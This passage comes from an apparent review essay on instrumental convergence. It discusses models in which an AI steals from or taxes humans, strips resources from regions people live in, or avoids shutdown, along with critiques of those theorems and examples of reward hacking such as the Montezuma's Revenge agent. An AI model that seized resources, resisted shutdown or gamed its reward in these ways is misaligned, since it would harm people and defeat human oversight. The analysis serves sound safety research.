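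This safeguard also works only if training produces the right attitude to risk. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model to be risk-averse when the stakes were low, then offered it choices with astronomically high stakes. The most successful training method raised the rate at which it picked the safe, cooperative option from 2.45% to 67%. That is a large improvement, but the model still failed to pick that option about a third of the time, which makes this a poor safeguard, and the choices were hypothetical. Dhoot and colleagues instead trained four models on a description of a risk-averse character. The training worked better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models, and all four became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

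### Buying, stealing and taxing

An agent can get resources from others without seizing them. Omohundro's list of ways to do so starts with trade and goes on to manipulation, theft, domination and murder. A planner compares how much it would lose by each method and picks the one with the smallest loss.

Taking by force uses up resources even when nobody retaliates, because the agent must first become strong enough. The economist Joshua Gans models this in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). His paperclip-making AI gets nothing from power itself and has to spend resources to gain it, but it can then take whatever weaker agents own. If each increase in power brings in more than it uses up, the AI ends up with everything. Others are protected only if the resources needed to gain power rise faster than the resources the AI takes.

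Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks when buying zinc would be the cheapest way to get it for an AI that needs it for paperclips and gives human welfare no weight. The AI steals the zinc if people do nothing about theft, since that saves it the market price, but buys it if they will take back stolen zinc and punish the AI severely enough. The threat is credible only if people would lose less by punishing the AI than by letting it keep the zinc. Zador's argument also requires that people find it worthwhile to retaliate.

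Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong to punish and that people cannot escape it. If it takes everything now, people will have little reason to produce more, so it may do better to take a share each period. Suppose it can steal 100 units now and 10 in every later period, or tax people 30 in every period. It prefers the tax if it values each period at least about 78% as much as the one before (70 ÷ 90). Thompson expects AIs to be this patient because they have no natural lifespan. People survive under the tax but get nothing in return for it.

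Patience makes the agent in Saklakov's model more willing to take control, while it makes the agent in Thompson's model less inclined to ruin the people it controls. A single patient agent could do both, seizing power and then levying a moderate tax. Thompson warns that training AIs to be short-sighted could backfire, because a powerful AI that doesn't care about next year's zinc has no reason to leave anyone able to produce it. He adds that even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay for zinc in advance if people otherwise refused to produce a surplus.

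All this assumes that the AI wants what people will produce later. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave a task to someone worse at it if your own time is more useful elsewhere. An AI might mine zinc better than people do and still prefer to use its computing power for engineering. Human work would then have some value to the AI, but perhaps less than what it could get from the land and energy people use. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers both what an AI produces and the resources it consumes, and argues that the partnership is unstable when the AI is far more capable. Trade with a planner is therefore safe only as long as no other option serves the planner's goals better.

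### The long tasks given to AI agents

Carlsmith thinks that many of the tasks people want AIs to do are too short to encourage gathering resources on a large scale. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers, but it may not have time. His examples of longer tasks include a week-long coding project, growing a company over five years and managing a retirement portfolio.

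The wording of a task can matter as much as its length. Suppose the agent from the first illustration, which can double its rate in ten steps, gets one of three instructions.

| Instruction | Doublings | Steps spent acquiring | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make as many units as possible in 100 steps | 8 | 80 | 256 |
| Make 100 units as soon as possible | 3 | 30 | 8 |
| Make 100 units within 100 steps | 0 | 0 | 1 |

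Under the second instruction, each of the first three doublings lets the agent finish sooner, cutting the total from 100 steps to 60, then 45, then 42.5. A fourth would raise it to 46.25. Under the third instruction, the agent can finish on time without investing, though it might want some spare capacity if it expected interruptions.

A coding project usually resembles the second or third instruction. Extra computing power may help, but the amount of work is limited, and an agent with a budget can rent what it needs. If it steals computing power instead, it risks having its user stop the project in exchange for a somewhat earlier finish. Growing a company or a portfolio is closer to the first instruction, because more money always helps. The owner asked for much of the acquisition in those cases. The danger comes when a prohibited method would bring in far more than the permitted ones and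 the agent expects to get away with it.

The agent may also care about more than its current task. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AIs that plan over an unlimited future, but he thinks training could produce them by accident. For example, an AI trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm in the distant future. Even during a ten-minute task, it would have a reason to gain resources it could use long afterwards.

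An AI that had to pay its own running costs would have an ongoing need for income too. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) simulates this with current frontier models, which had to complete tasks to earn credits for their instance's upkeep. Other things being equal, the models consistently preferred more credits to fewer, but they would give some up to do the kinds of task they favoured. They therefore treated income as one consideration among several, at least in a fictional setting where they had no way to steal it.

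## How many goals make resources worth having

The coffee errand, the paperclip order and the agent with 100 steps each had one known goal, so we could calculate whether more resources would help. The pessimists' reply to LeCun is about most goals, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies which goals to include and how to count them. Turner complained that the participants in the 2019 debate settled neither the environment nor the likely objectives. LeCun could therefore think of a coffee robot and Olds of a stock trader, and both examples were sound.

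Several researchers have since supplied at least some of the missing parts. In all their models, the planner chooses the best plan available. How often it seeks resources depends only on *p*, the share of possible goals that make resources or power worth having in a given situation. Any resource-seeking in these models therefore happens without a blind drive.

### Taking a region apart

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a model universe divided into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and some actions use up resources while others produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects the total. Some optimists expect a powerful AI to leave people alone because it has no interest in them, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares used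 the model to test whether indifference protects a region.

An agent that doesn't care about a region will usually still take resources from it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it borrows and produces something extra, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Suppose a cheap lunch in the ignored region borrows only resources the agent isn't using elsewhere, and what it produces lets the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, it still takes them whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in the region.

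In their toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of cells set to 0 or 1. The agent can destroy a cell to gain one unit of energy, or use a unit to switch a cell from 0 to 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in its home region. Suppose that region has four 0s, and a region where people live has four 1s. Using only its own cells, the agent can destroy two and switch the other two, which leaves two 1s at home. If it destroys the people's cells instead, it can switch all four of its own.

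Suppose the agent values each 1 at home at 1 and each 1 in the people's region at *w*. Burning the people's cells gives a total of 4, and leaving them alone gives 2 + 4*w*. The agent therefore burns the cells if *w* is below 0.5 and spares them if it is above. The agent is fully context-sensitive, since a small change in *w* around 0.5 changes what it does.

Even above 0.5, the people are safe only because their cells are already 1s. If they preferred 0s, an agent that cared about their region would change the 0s to 1s, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in any region the agent values. They conclude that human preferences would be unlikely to survive unless the agent cared about the region in the right way.

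The agent in the model can also trade, but only while force would get it less. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that anyone who expects a powerful AI to ignore humanity must show that stripping the Earth would take more resources than it yielded. They think this implausible, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. However, their agent can foresee exactly what its actions will achieve, so the risk of a failed attack, which Zador's argument relied heavily on, hardly arises.

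These theorems show that an agent will leave a region alone only if it values the region a good deal or gains little from its resources. They don't measure how many goals meet these conditions.

### Swapping the rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) precisely defines "most goals". It uses Markov decision processes, as Russell did, but keeps the environment fixed and varies the reward for each state.

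A hypothetical agent can either accept permanent shutdown or walk down a corridor and settle for good in room A or room B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown, room A and room B in six ways. For a very patient agent, only the final state matters, so shutdown is best in two of the six cases and staying on is best in the other four.

If shutdown is best under some goal, swapping the rewards for shutdown and room A gives a goal under which room A is best. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so the goals that favour shutdown can't be in the majority. The goals for which room B is best also favour staying on, which puts that side in the majority. This works for any set of rewards. Turner and colleagues compare it to a vote among all the reshuffled versions of a goal, in which the larger set of options never loses. They apply the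 same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of different situations, so most ways of assigning rewards favour staying alive.

They define the power of a state as how well the agent can do from there, averaged over the possible reward functions:

power of *s* = ((1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ*) × average of (best total reward from *s* − reward at *s*).

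Here *γ* is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to each step's reward relative to the step before. The formula leaves out the reward at *s* because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent must accept whatever reward shutdown has. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With three places, the power is 3/4.

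The discount factor decides how much these extra options matter. When *γ* is 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for the corridor. Neither is more likely to be higher, so the rooms beyond make no difference. When *γ* is close to 1, the corridor hardly matters and the agent compares shutdown with the best room. With *n* rooms and independent random rewards, the share of goals that favour staying on is

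(1 − *γ*) × 1/2 + *γ* × *n* ÷ (*n* + 1).

| Rooms | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = 0.6 | *γ* = 0.9 | *γ* close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 65% | 67% |
| 9 | 50% | 74% | 86% | 90% |
| 99 | 50% | 79% | 94% | 99% |

The top left of the table shows LeCun's case, where tasks are short, alternatives are few, and staying on is useful for about half of goals. In the pessimists' case, at the bottom right, a planner would behave almost identically to a system with a blind drive.

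Gaining more power is not always optimal, even when there is no penalty for gaining it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can move to a place with access to three final states or to a place with access to only two of them. The first place has more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but going there is optimal for only a third of goals. For the rest it is a detour, because the agent's favourite final state is one of the two it can reach by the other route. A planner would not take a detour to gain power it doesn't need, but an agent with a fixed drive for power would.

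Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to keep their options open and, if they are patient enough, to avoid shutdown. They only conjecture that patient agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense. The proofs cover agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, and the versions that hold for every discount factor require one part of that world to contain an exact copy of another. Turner and colleagues state that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

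### Tea, coffee and cocoa

The agent in Tarsney's model moves through a decision tree and cares only about the final outcome. The tree can contain chance events, so at each position the agent can choose from a set of lotteries, each of which gives a probability to every outcome. The model doesn't require a stream of rewards, or one part of the world to contain an exact copy of another. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney assumes that swapping the values a goal gives to two outcomes produces an equally likely goal, that no goal is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

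Suppose an agent can have tea, coffee or cocoa, and each is equally likely to be its favourite. One path leads to a café that serves tea and coffee, and another leads to a café that serves all three. If the agent's favourite is cocoa, it takes the path to the larger menu. Otherwise both cafés are equally good and it picks at random. Overall it chooses the larger menu two times in three. The larger menu is never worse, but for most goals it is no better, and an agent with one of those goals wouldn't give up anything to have cocoa on the menu.

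Now suppose that one path leads to a machine that serves one of three drinks at random, each with probability 1/3. The other leads to a machine that lets the agent raise the probability of any one drink to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. The second machine enlarges the agent's options in every direction, since the agent can shift the odds towards or away from any drink. If the agent values its favourite drink at 1, the next at 0.5 and the last at 0, the random machine is worth 0.5 and the adjustable one 0.625. The adjustable machine is better unless the agent values all the drinks equally, so a random agent chooses it with probability 1.

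With these values, the agent would also accept up to a 20% chance of ending up with its least favourite drink in order to reach the adjustable machine. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to enlarging an agent's options in every direction, though he admits that this idealises them. Survival usually does so too, because a living agent can either do nothing, with the same result as if it were dead, or do something else.

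Real choices usually involve giving up some options to gain others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His counterexample also works with three drinks. One machine lets the agent rule out a drink, then serves each of the other two with probability 1/2. Another lets the agent raise the probability of one drink to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

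| What the agent likes | Value of ruling out one drink | Value of boosting one drink |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three drinks | 1 | 0.8 |
| Only one of the three | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Suppose an agent values the three drinks at 1, *m* and 0. If *m* is above 1/3, the agent is easy enough to please that it prefers the machine that lets it rule out the worst drink. If *m* is below 1/3, it prefers the machine that gives it a better chance of getting its favorite. Without knowing the agent's goals, we can't tell how likely *m* is to be above 1/3, so we can't say which machine gives more power in any sense that would predict the agent's choice.

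Absolute power avoids this difficulty. A machine that serves any drink on request is worth 1 to every agent, so no machine is worth more. The agent that likes only one drink would accept up to a 40% chance of the worst outcome to replace the boosting machine with this one. The agent that likes two drinks, and can already rule out the third, would accept no risk. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, which is why Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about an AI that could plausibly control nearly everything. He expects it to predict much less about AIs in a world of strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive lives, such as a quiet one.

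An agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. His example is a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them asked for, so each has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves it to others to work out how often that happens.

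### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also gives an agent random goals, but he finds only weak tendencies. His agent, Sia, assigns a value to every possible world, where a world includes everything that happens, including Sia's own choices. The values are independent and come from distributions with the same average. Given any two plans, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either one, even if one involves gathering resources.

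Sia shows three biases when she has more than two plans to choose from. She tends to prefer plans that leave less to chance, because a plan that might lead to many different worlds has a middling expected value and is seldom the best. She also tends to keep her present desires and to choose steps that leave her more choices later. This last bias weakens as her options run out. Suppose she can take a prize today or wait, with a different prize on offer each day for five days. She takes the first prize only if it is her favourite, so she waits with a probability of 4/5. By the fourth day, only two prizes remain and the probability has fallen to 1/2.

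Gallow argues that these biases fall far short of the subgoals on Bostrom's list. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play the first round, because playing leads to more choices. A bias towards further choices can therefore endanger her survival. Gallow adds that an act can become more likely and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion may say 500 million more often than 456,034, but few say either.

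He also objects to inferring that something is worth pursuing because it is useful. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, making herself cleverer first would only delay the delivery. The acquisition rule already allows for this.

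The best reply to Gallow appeared in the comments on his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?* A commenter pointed out that two particular plans can be equally likely to be better, even though nearly all the best plans begin with the same step. Suppose a dial starts at 0 and an agent has ten moves, each of which can turn it by up to one place. The agent can instead spend its first move on an upgrade that lets each of the other nine turn the dial by up to ten places. Its goal is to finish on a particular whole number from −90 to 90, each equally likely to be the target.

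Without the upgrade, the agent can reach only 21 of the 181 numbers. The other 160 goals, or 88%, require it to upgrade first, so instrumental convergence holds here. Gallow's result about pairs of plans also holds, since a plan that finishes on 3 without upgrading is exactly as likely to suit the agent as a plan that upgrades and finishes on 57.

Gallow answered that two biases compete in cases like the commenter's. More plans may begin by gaining capability, but their results may also be less predictable, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The commenter replied that both biases disappear if the upgrade leaves the number of available actions unchanged and the agent knows exactly what each action does. The dial example nearly meets these conditions, and the upgrade is still strongly favored.

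Upgrading has the advantage because the goal concerns only where the dial ends up. If the agent had separate, unrelated feelings about every sequence of moves, upgrading would have no special advantage. Gallow defends modelling desires this way by arguing that an AI calculating digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations. He is right that an agent can care about means as well as ends. But another commenter objected to making the values of different worlds independent, since similar worlds should usually have similar values. If the values were independent, Sia might love one history and hate another that differs from it by a single keystroke. The people who give AIs tasks mostly care about results, so the dial seems a better model of the goals they are likely to specify.

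In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises a different objection to the claim that resources help with almost any goal. He argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative, so the claim is incomplete without a stated alternative. Gathering resources may give an agent a better chance of success than doing nothing, but a worse chance than pursuing the goal directly. This is a fair objection to the informal claim, but it has less force against the theorems, which compare each action with the others available. In the dial example, upgrading beats every other first move for 88% of goals.

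### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about AI often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue so much of it that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but Thorstad thinks the argument's supporters have mostly defended the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

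In Tarsney's terms, an agent like Thorstad already does well without more power and would lose a lot by seizing it. The theorems allow for such agents, so Thorstad's example doesn't refute them. It does show that a high *p* for keeping a few more options open is weak evidence about *p* for taking over the world. Tarsney answers that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. That is true, but none of the theorems yields such a probability for a real AI.

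The first of Thorstad's three objections to Turner and colleagues is that their theorems are about avoiding shutdown, not disempowering humanity. A machine that wanted to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, but so might a machine with no such wish. Someone could reply that the second machine might still have to disempower people to keep them from reaching the switch. That depends on what other protection is available and what the machine would lose by each method, as with Russell's robot, and the theorems don't settle it.

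His second objection is to how they count goals. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has 99 states and the world outside has two rooms, Dreamland contains the best state for 99 of every 101 goals. The argument that showed most agents avoid shutdown would now show that most patient agents choose to count sheep for ever. If that is right, designers could easily remove the danger by adding a Dreamland.

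Defenders of the theorems can reply that no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting, so the 99 states should count as one. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it gives up the original method of counting states, which was supposed to show what agents would do without assuming anything about what they care about. Anyone who merges the sheep states has made such an assumption, and must then also ask whether the agent cares about the differences between rooms. The percentages in the table of rooms have the same weakness, because they depend on how finely someone divides up the world. Pessimists can still argue that an active agent can bring about far more of the differences that matter to real goals than a sleeping one can. This is plausible, but it needs separate evidence about what real goals are like.

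Thorstad's third objection is that reshuffling an agent's values gives little evidence of how the agent will behave. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a possible person who would rather rob her, but Thorstad could not easily have turned out that way. Listing more crimes he could commit against her adds many more reshuffled versions of him that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He expects that a capable AI trained on reasonably good data would be similarly unlikely to end up with a random rearrangement of decent values.

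Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that counting every reshuffled goal equally is a choice, that some goals are more likely than others in practice, and that designers try to specify good ones. They reply that it may be hard to find a goal that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad counters that language models have moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave the right reasons. This shows that the model could identify what people would object to, but it is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do during a long task, with the means to act.

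One of the commenters on Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary way to weight goals is by how often training produces them. Turner has since moved in a similar direction. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as an AI's goal, because rewards shape what a system learns, but the system needn't end up wanting them. On this view, researchers who want to find *p* have to learn which goals training produces instead of counting reward functions. They also have to learn whether the resulting AI pursues resources only as a means to those goals or also wants them for their own sake.

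## How a planned subgoal can become a standing goal

In the formal models, a planner rechecks its subgoals at every step, and rechecking takes no time or computation. A real planner has limited amounts of both, so it can check only sometimes, and between checks it may keep pursuing subgoals that have become pointless.

Suppose a subgoal loses its payoff about once every 1,000 steps. The planner wastes one unit for each step it spends on a useless subgoal, and each check uses five units. If it checks every 100 steps, checking uses 0.05 units a step. The payoff vanishes on average halfway between two checks, so the planner wastes about 50 steps each time, which adds another 0.05 units a step. This interval gives the lowest total. Checking more often would make the planner more context-sensitive, but the extra checks would use more units than they saved, so the best planner still pursues a useless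 subgoal for about 50 steps. If a check used only 0.05 units, the best interval would be ten steps, and the planner would waste about five steps each time.

### Why stable plans are useful

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that people plan ahead for two main reasons. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to decide some things before the moment of action. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Once Bratman intends to fly home on Sunday, he can work out how to get to the airport, and his spouse can plan to meet him when he lands. If he reconsidered the plan every few minutes, it would be little use for either purpose.

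Bratman describes someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets are more expensive than expected. If they reconsidered, they might prefer the concert. But reconsidering takes time and could upset other plans built around the theatre, and the concert may not be enough of an improvement to justify that. It can therefore be reasonable to carry out a plan that one would not choose afresh.

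People can't work out every time whether a plan is worth reconsidering, because that would also take thought. Bratman says they mostly rely on habits of reconsideration, which are reasonable if they serve the person's desires well enough in the long run. *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992), a reply to Bratman, explains some of the stability of intentions more simply, as an effect of scheduling. Any system whose reasoning takes time has to schedule that reasoning, and its intentions stay in place until it reviews them. A machine with no human psychology would therefore also keep its plans for a while.

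In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned these ideas into a design for an artificial agent. By default, the agent ignores options that conflict with its plans. A separate mechanism, the filter override, lets a problem or opportunity reopen a plan if it is important enough. The override needs to be sensitive enough to catch changes that matter, but not so sensitive that the agent is constantly deliberating.

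No setting removes both kinds of error. As Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the override must use less computation than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. The override therefore can't perfectly predict what deliberation would decide. Cariani proposes that an agent should reopen a plan when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect the agent can assess with very little computation. For example, someone who has booked a trip to a Broadway musical might reconsider on hearing that a favourite artist is playing near home that night.

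This kind of trigger responds to new options, but an agent that has gradually gathered enough of a resource may not meet any. This could be part of why Hsee's volunteers earned too many jokes unless someone first asked how many they wanted.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Researchers have used Tileworld to test how often an agent should reconsider its plan. Tileworld is a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by carrying tiles to holes. Holes appear and disappear as the agent works, so a plan can become useless before the agent finishes it. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider often.

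The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time re-examining plans that were still good. Faster change favored the cautious agents, who noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. The results also depended on how much information the agents had and how reliably their actions worked.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. Her agents had to maintain their fuel supply, could stockpile tiles, and scored more when a tile's shape matched the hole. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 trials for each combination.

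The most committed agent outscored the least committed one on average at all 11 speeds, and the difference was statistically significant at nine of them. As the world sped up, the advantage of commitment grew and then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a faster world, an agent has less time to respond, so it gains more by not stopping to think. But it also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores matters more.

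Pollack's results differ from Kinny and Georgeff's at high speeds, where her committed agents never fell behind. Her agents had more to think about, so reconsidering may have taken them longer. Her fastest world may also have been too slow for cautious agents to score higher, since the advantage of commitment was already shrinking. But in both studies, agents often scored higher by reconsidering less, even if they sometimes pursued a hole that was no longer the best choice. Designers who want only a high score may therefore have good reason to build an agent that is slow to drop its subgoals.

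### If planning becomes cheap

A machine that could plan with very little computation would have less reason to put off checking. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models an agent whose plan breaks down partway through. The agent can repair the plan, make a new one or give up the goal. The model also includes a penalty for every step the agent changes, because people and other agents may be relying on the old plan.

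Suppose repairing a plan and making a new one both take no effort. The repaired plan is worth five units less than the new one, but it changes only two steps instead of 14. The agent should choose the repaired plan if the penalty for each changed step is more than 5 ÷ 12, or about 0.42 units. If nobody relies on the original plan, the penalty is zero and the agent should choose the new one. Tewari concludes that as language models make replanning easier, other people's reliance on a plan will become the only reason to stick to it.

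This supports LeCun's side for a machine that thinks fast and works alone. A machine that works with many people may have good reason to keep its plans longer. When disruptions keep coming, the best policy in Tewari's model is to continue with a plan that the agent would never choose if it were starting from scratch, and to revise it only once it fits the situation badly enough.

Planning still uses resources in language-model agents. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of agent. One guessed at whatever it couldn't see and planned all the way to the goal, while the other planned only as far as it had observed. Both solved about the same share of problems. In a navigation task, the guessing agents made more failed attempts, but when they had statistics about the likely layout, they needed about 40% fewer calls to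 the model. They treated these statistics almost as facts, although a typical one held only about 85% of the time.

A planner can go wrong in this way because it doesn't realise there is anything to check, not only because it decides that a check would take too much effort. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an agent settles on one interpretation of its task early and follows it for the rest of the run. The work can look coherent throughout, so an observer may not notice the problem either.

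### Wanting the means for itself

A planner that rarely checks its subgoals will still drop a useless one eventually. A subgoal lasts longer if the agent comes to want it for its own sake. John Stuart Mill's classic example in *Utilitarianism* (1861) is money. He wrote that money is no more desirable in itself than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that its worth lies in what it buys. Yet people often come to care more about having money than about using it, and their desire for it can keep growing while their desires for the things it would buy fade. Mill thought people could come to want power and fame in the same way, although these also bring some immediate pleasure. He did not consider this a defect, because he believed people also come to love virtue this way.

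In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport named this process the functional autonomy of motives. In one of his examples, a sailor comes to love the sea while trying to earn a living, and still longs for it after he becomes a wealthy banker with no need to sail. In another, a good workman feels compelled to do a neat job even when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it.

These examples are plausible, but they don't establish where the motives came from. The sailor may have loved the sea from his first voyage, and a miser may still be hoarding money out of fear of poverty. To show that a means had become an end, a researcher would need evidence that the person first wanted the thing only for what it led to, then lost that reason and still wanted it. The habit experiments control what an action was originally for, but a rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit may not want anything.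 The change also doesn't always happen, since many people work for decades without coming to love their jobs.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that human values develop largely in this way. People start with a few early values and develop strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become fixed, and people then develop further strategies to serve them. Ngo compares this to the genes that plants use to make chlorophyll, which rarely change because so many later genes depend on them, rather than because evolution specially favours them. He therefore doubts that goals divide neatly into means and ends, and he welcomes the richer set of goals that the process creates.

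Bratman's account of plans suggests how a strategy could become fixed even if the agent never came to want it for itself. As an agent builds more plans around an intention, reconsidering it takes more work, because the agent has to check how any alternative would affect those plans. If each check in the earlier example used 500 units instead of five, the best interval between checks would rise from 100 steps to 1,000, and the agent would pursue a useless subgoal for about 500 steps before dropping it. It would then look much more like an agent with a built-in drive, although its final goal wouldn't have changed.

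Critics of Ngo's view reply that an agent still tends to drop a goal that began as a means when it conflicts with its original purpose. Someone who sells apple pies only to make money will stop if the pies start losing money, however long they have been selling them. One critic compares subgoals to employees, whom a company can dismiss when they stop being useful. The comparison allows for exceptions, since some employees are hard to dismiss and may even come to influence what the company does.

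An agent that foresaw such a change would also have reason to prevent it, because its later self would spend resources on things it doesn't want now. A highly capable planner might therefore control its subgoals more tightly than people do. This assumes that the agent notices the change in time and can stop it.

The pie seller stops because the clash shows up in the accounts. The pursuit of money or power is less likely to be tested this way, since either could always turn out to be useful later. A miser can save for years without any single year's saving being obviously pointless. If any means are likely to become ends unnoticed, all-purpose resources are strong candidates. A goal can also persist after losing a clash, as when Allport's banker stays at the bank but still misses the sea.

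### When the designer rewards the means

A means can also become an agent's end because someone rewards the agent for it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much harm a small reward of this kind can do. Their example is an MDP with three states. The rewards that represent what the designer really wants are 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental state and a large number *M* in the terminal state.

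In the common and instrumental states, the agent can choose to move or stay. At each step, an attempt to move from the common state to the instrumental state succeeds with only a small probability, *ε*. A move from the instrumental state always leads to the terminal state, and the agent then always returns to the common state. The agent's objective is to maximize its average reward over an unlimited future.

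Let *M* be 100 and *ε* be 0.01. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the others. It therefore takes 102 steps to earn 100 − 1 = 99, which is about 0.97 a step. No other policy does as well. The longer version of the paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), proves the general formula for this average:

*ε* × (*M* − 1) ÷ (1 + 2*ε*).

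Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the agent a reward of *x* for being in the instrumental state, but gets the other rewards right. The agent then gets (100 + *x*) ÷ 102 per step for a full circuit and *x* per step for staying in the instrumental state, so staying is better if *x* is greater than 100 ÷ 101, or about 0.99. If *x* is 1, a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal, the agent gets 1 per step by staying and 0.99 by moving on. It therefore stays forever, and the designer gets −1 per step instead of 0.97.

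The result depends on two properties of the environment:

- The states with high rewards are ones that the agent can't visit often.
- Some other states lead to high rewards and are easy to stay in or revisit, but their own true reward is well below average.

Changing *ε* shows how much the first property matters. The table keeps *M* at 100.

| Chance of leaving the common state, *ε* | Best true average per step | Mistaken reward above which the agent stays |
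|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 8.25 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 24.75 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 33 | 50 |

When the agent can return to its goal quickly, only a large mistake does damage. A small extra reward in the instrumental state would also hardly affect the choices of an agent that could not linger there, and lingering would do less harm if that state were good in itself.

The mistake in this example is in the reward, not in the agent's planning. The designer wanted something only as a means but rewarded it as though it were worth having for itself. The agent could recheck its plan at every step, and each time it would correctly find that staying earned the most reward.

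Such mistakes are easy to make when a system learns its reward from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and choose them for her health. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people choose for immediate reward, but they often choose with the future in mind. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this while comparing single steps, the method gives each state a reward equal, up to a constant, to its value, meaning how well things can be expected to go from there.

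With *M* at 100 and *ε* at 0.01, the instrumental state's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, because it is one step from the goal. An agent rewarded by value would therefore never leave it. Even a mixture of 97% true reward and 3% value would raise the instrumental state's reward to about 1.9, enough to keep the agent there.

The theorem covers only this simple environment, but similar failures have occurred in practice. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward inferred from human feedback. It had to cross a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In an older experiment, an agent steering a bicycle was rewarded for getting closer to its destination and learned to circle the destination without arriving.

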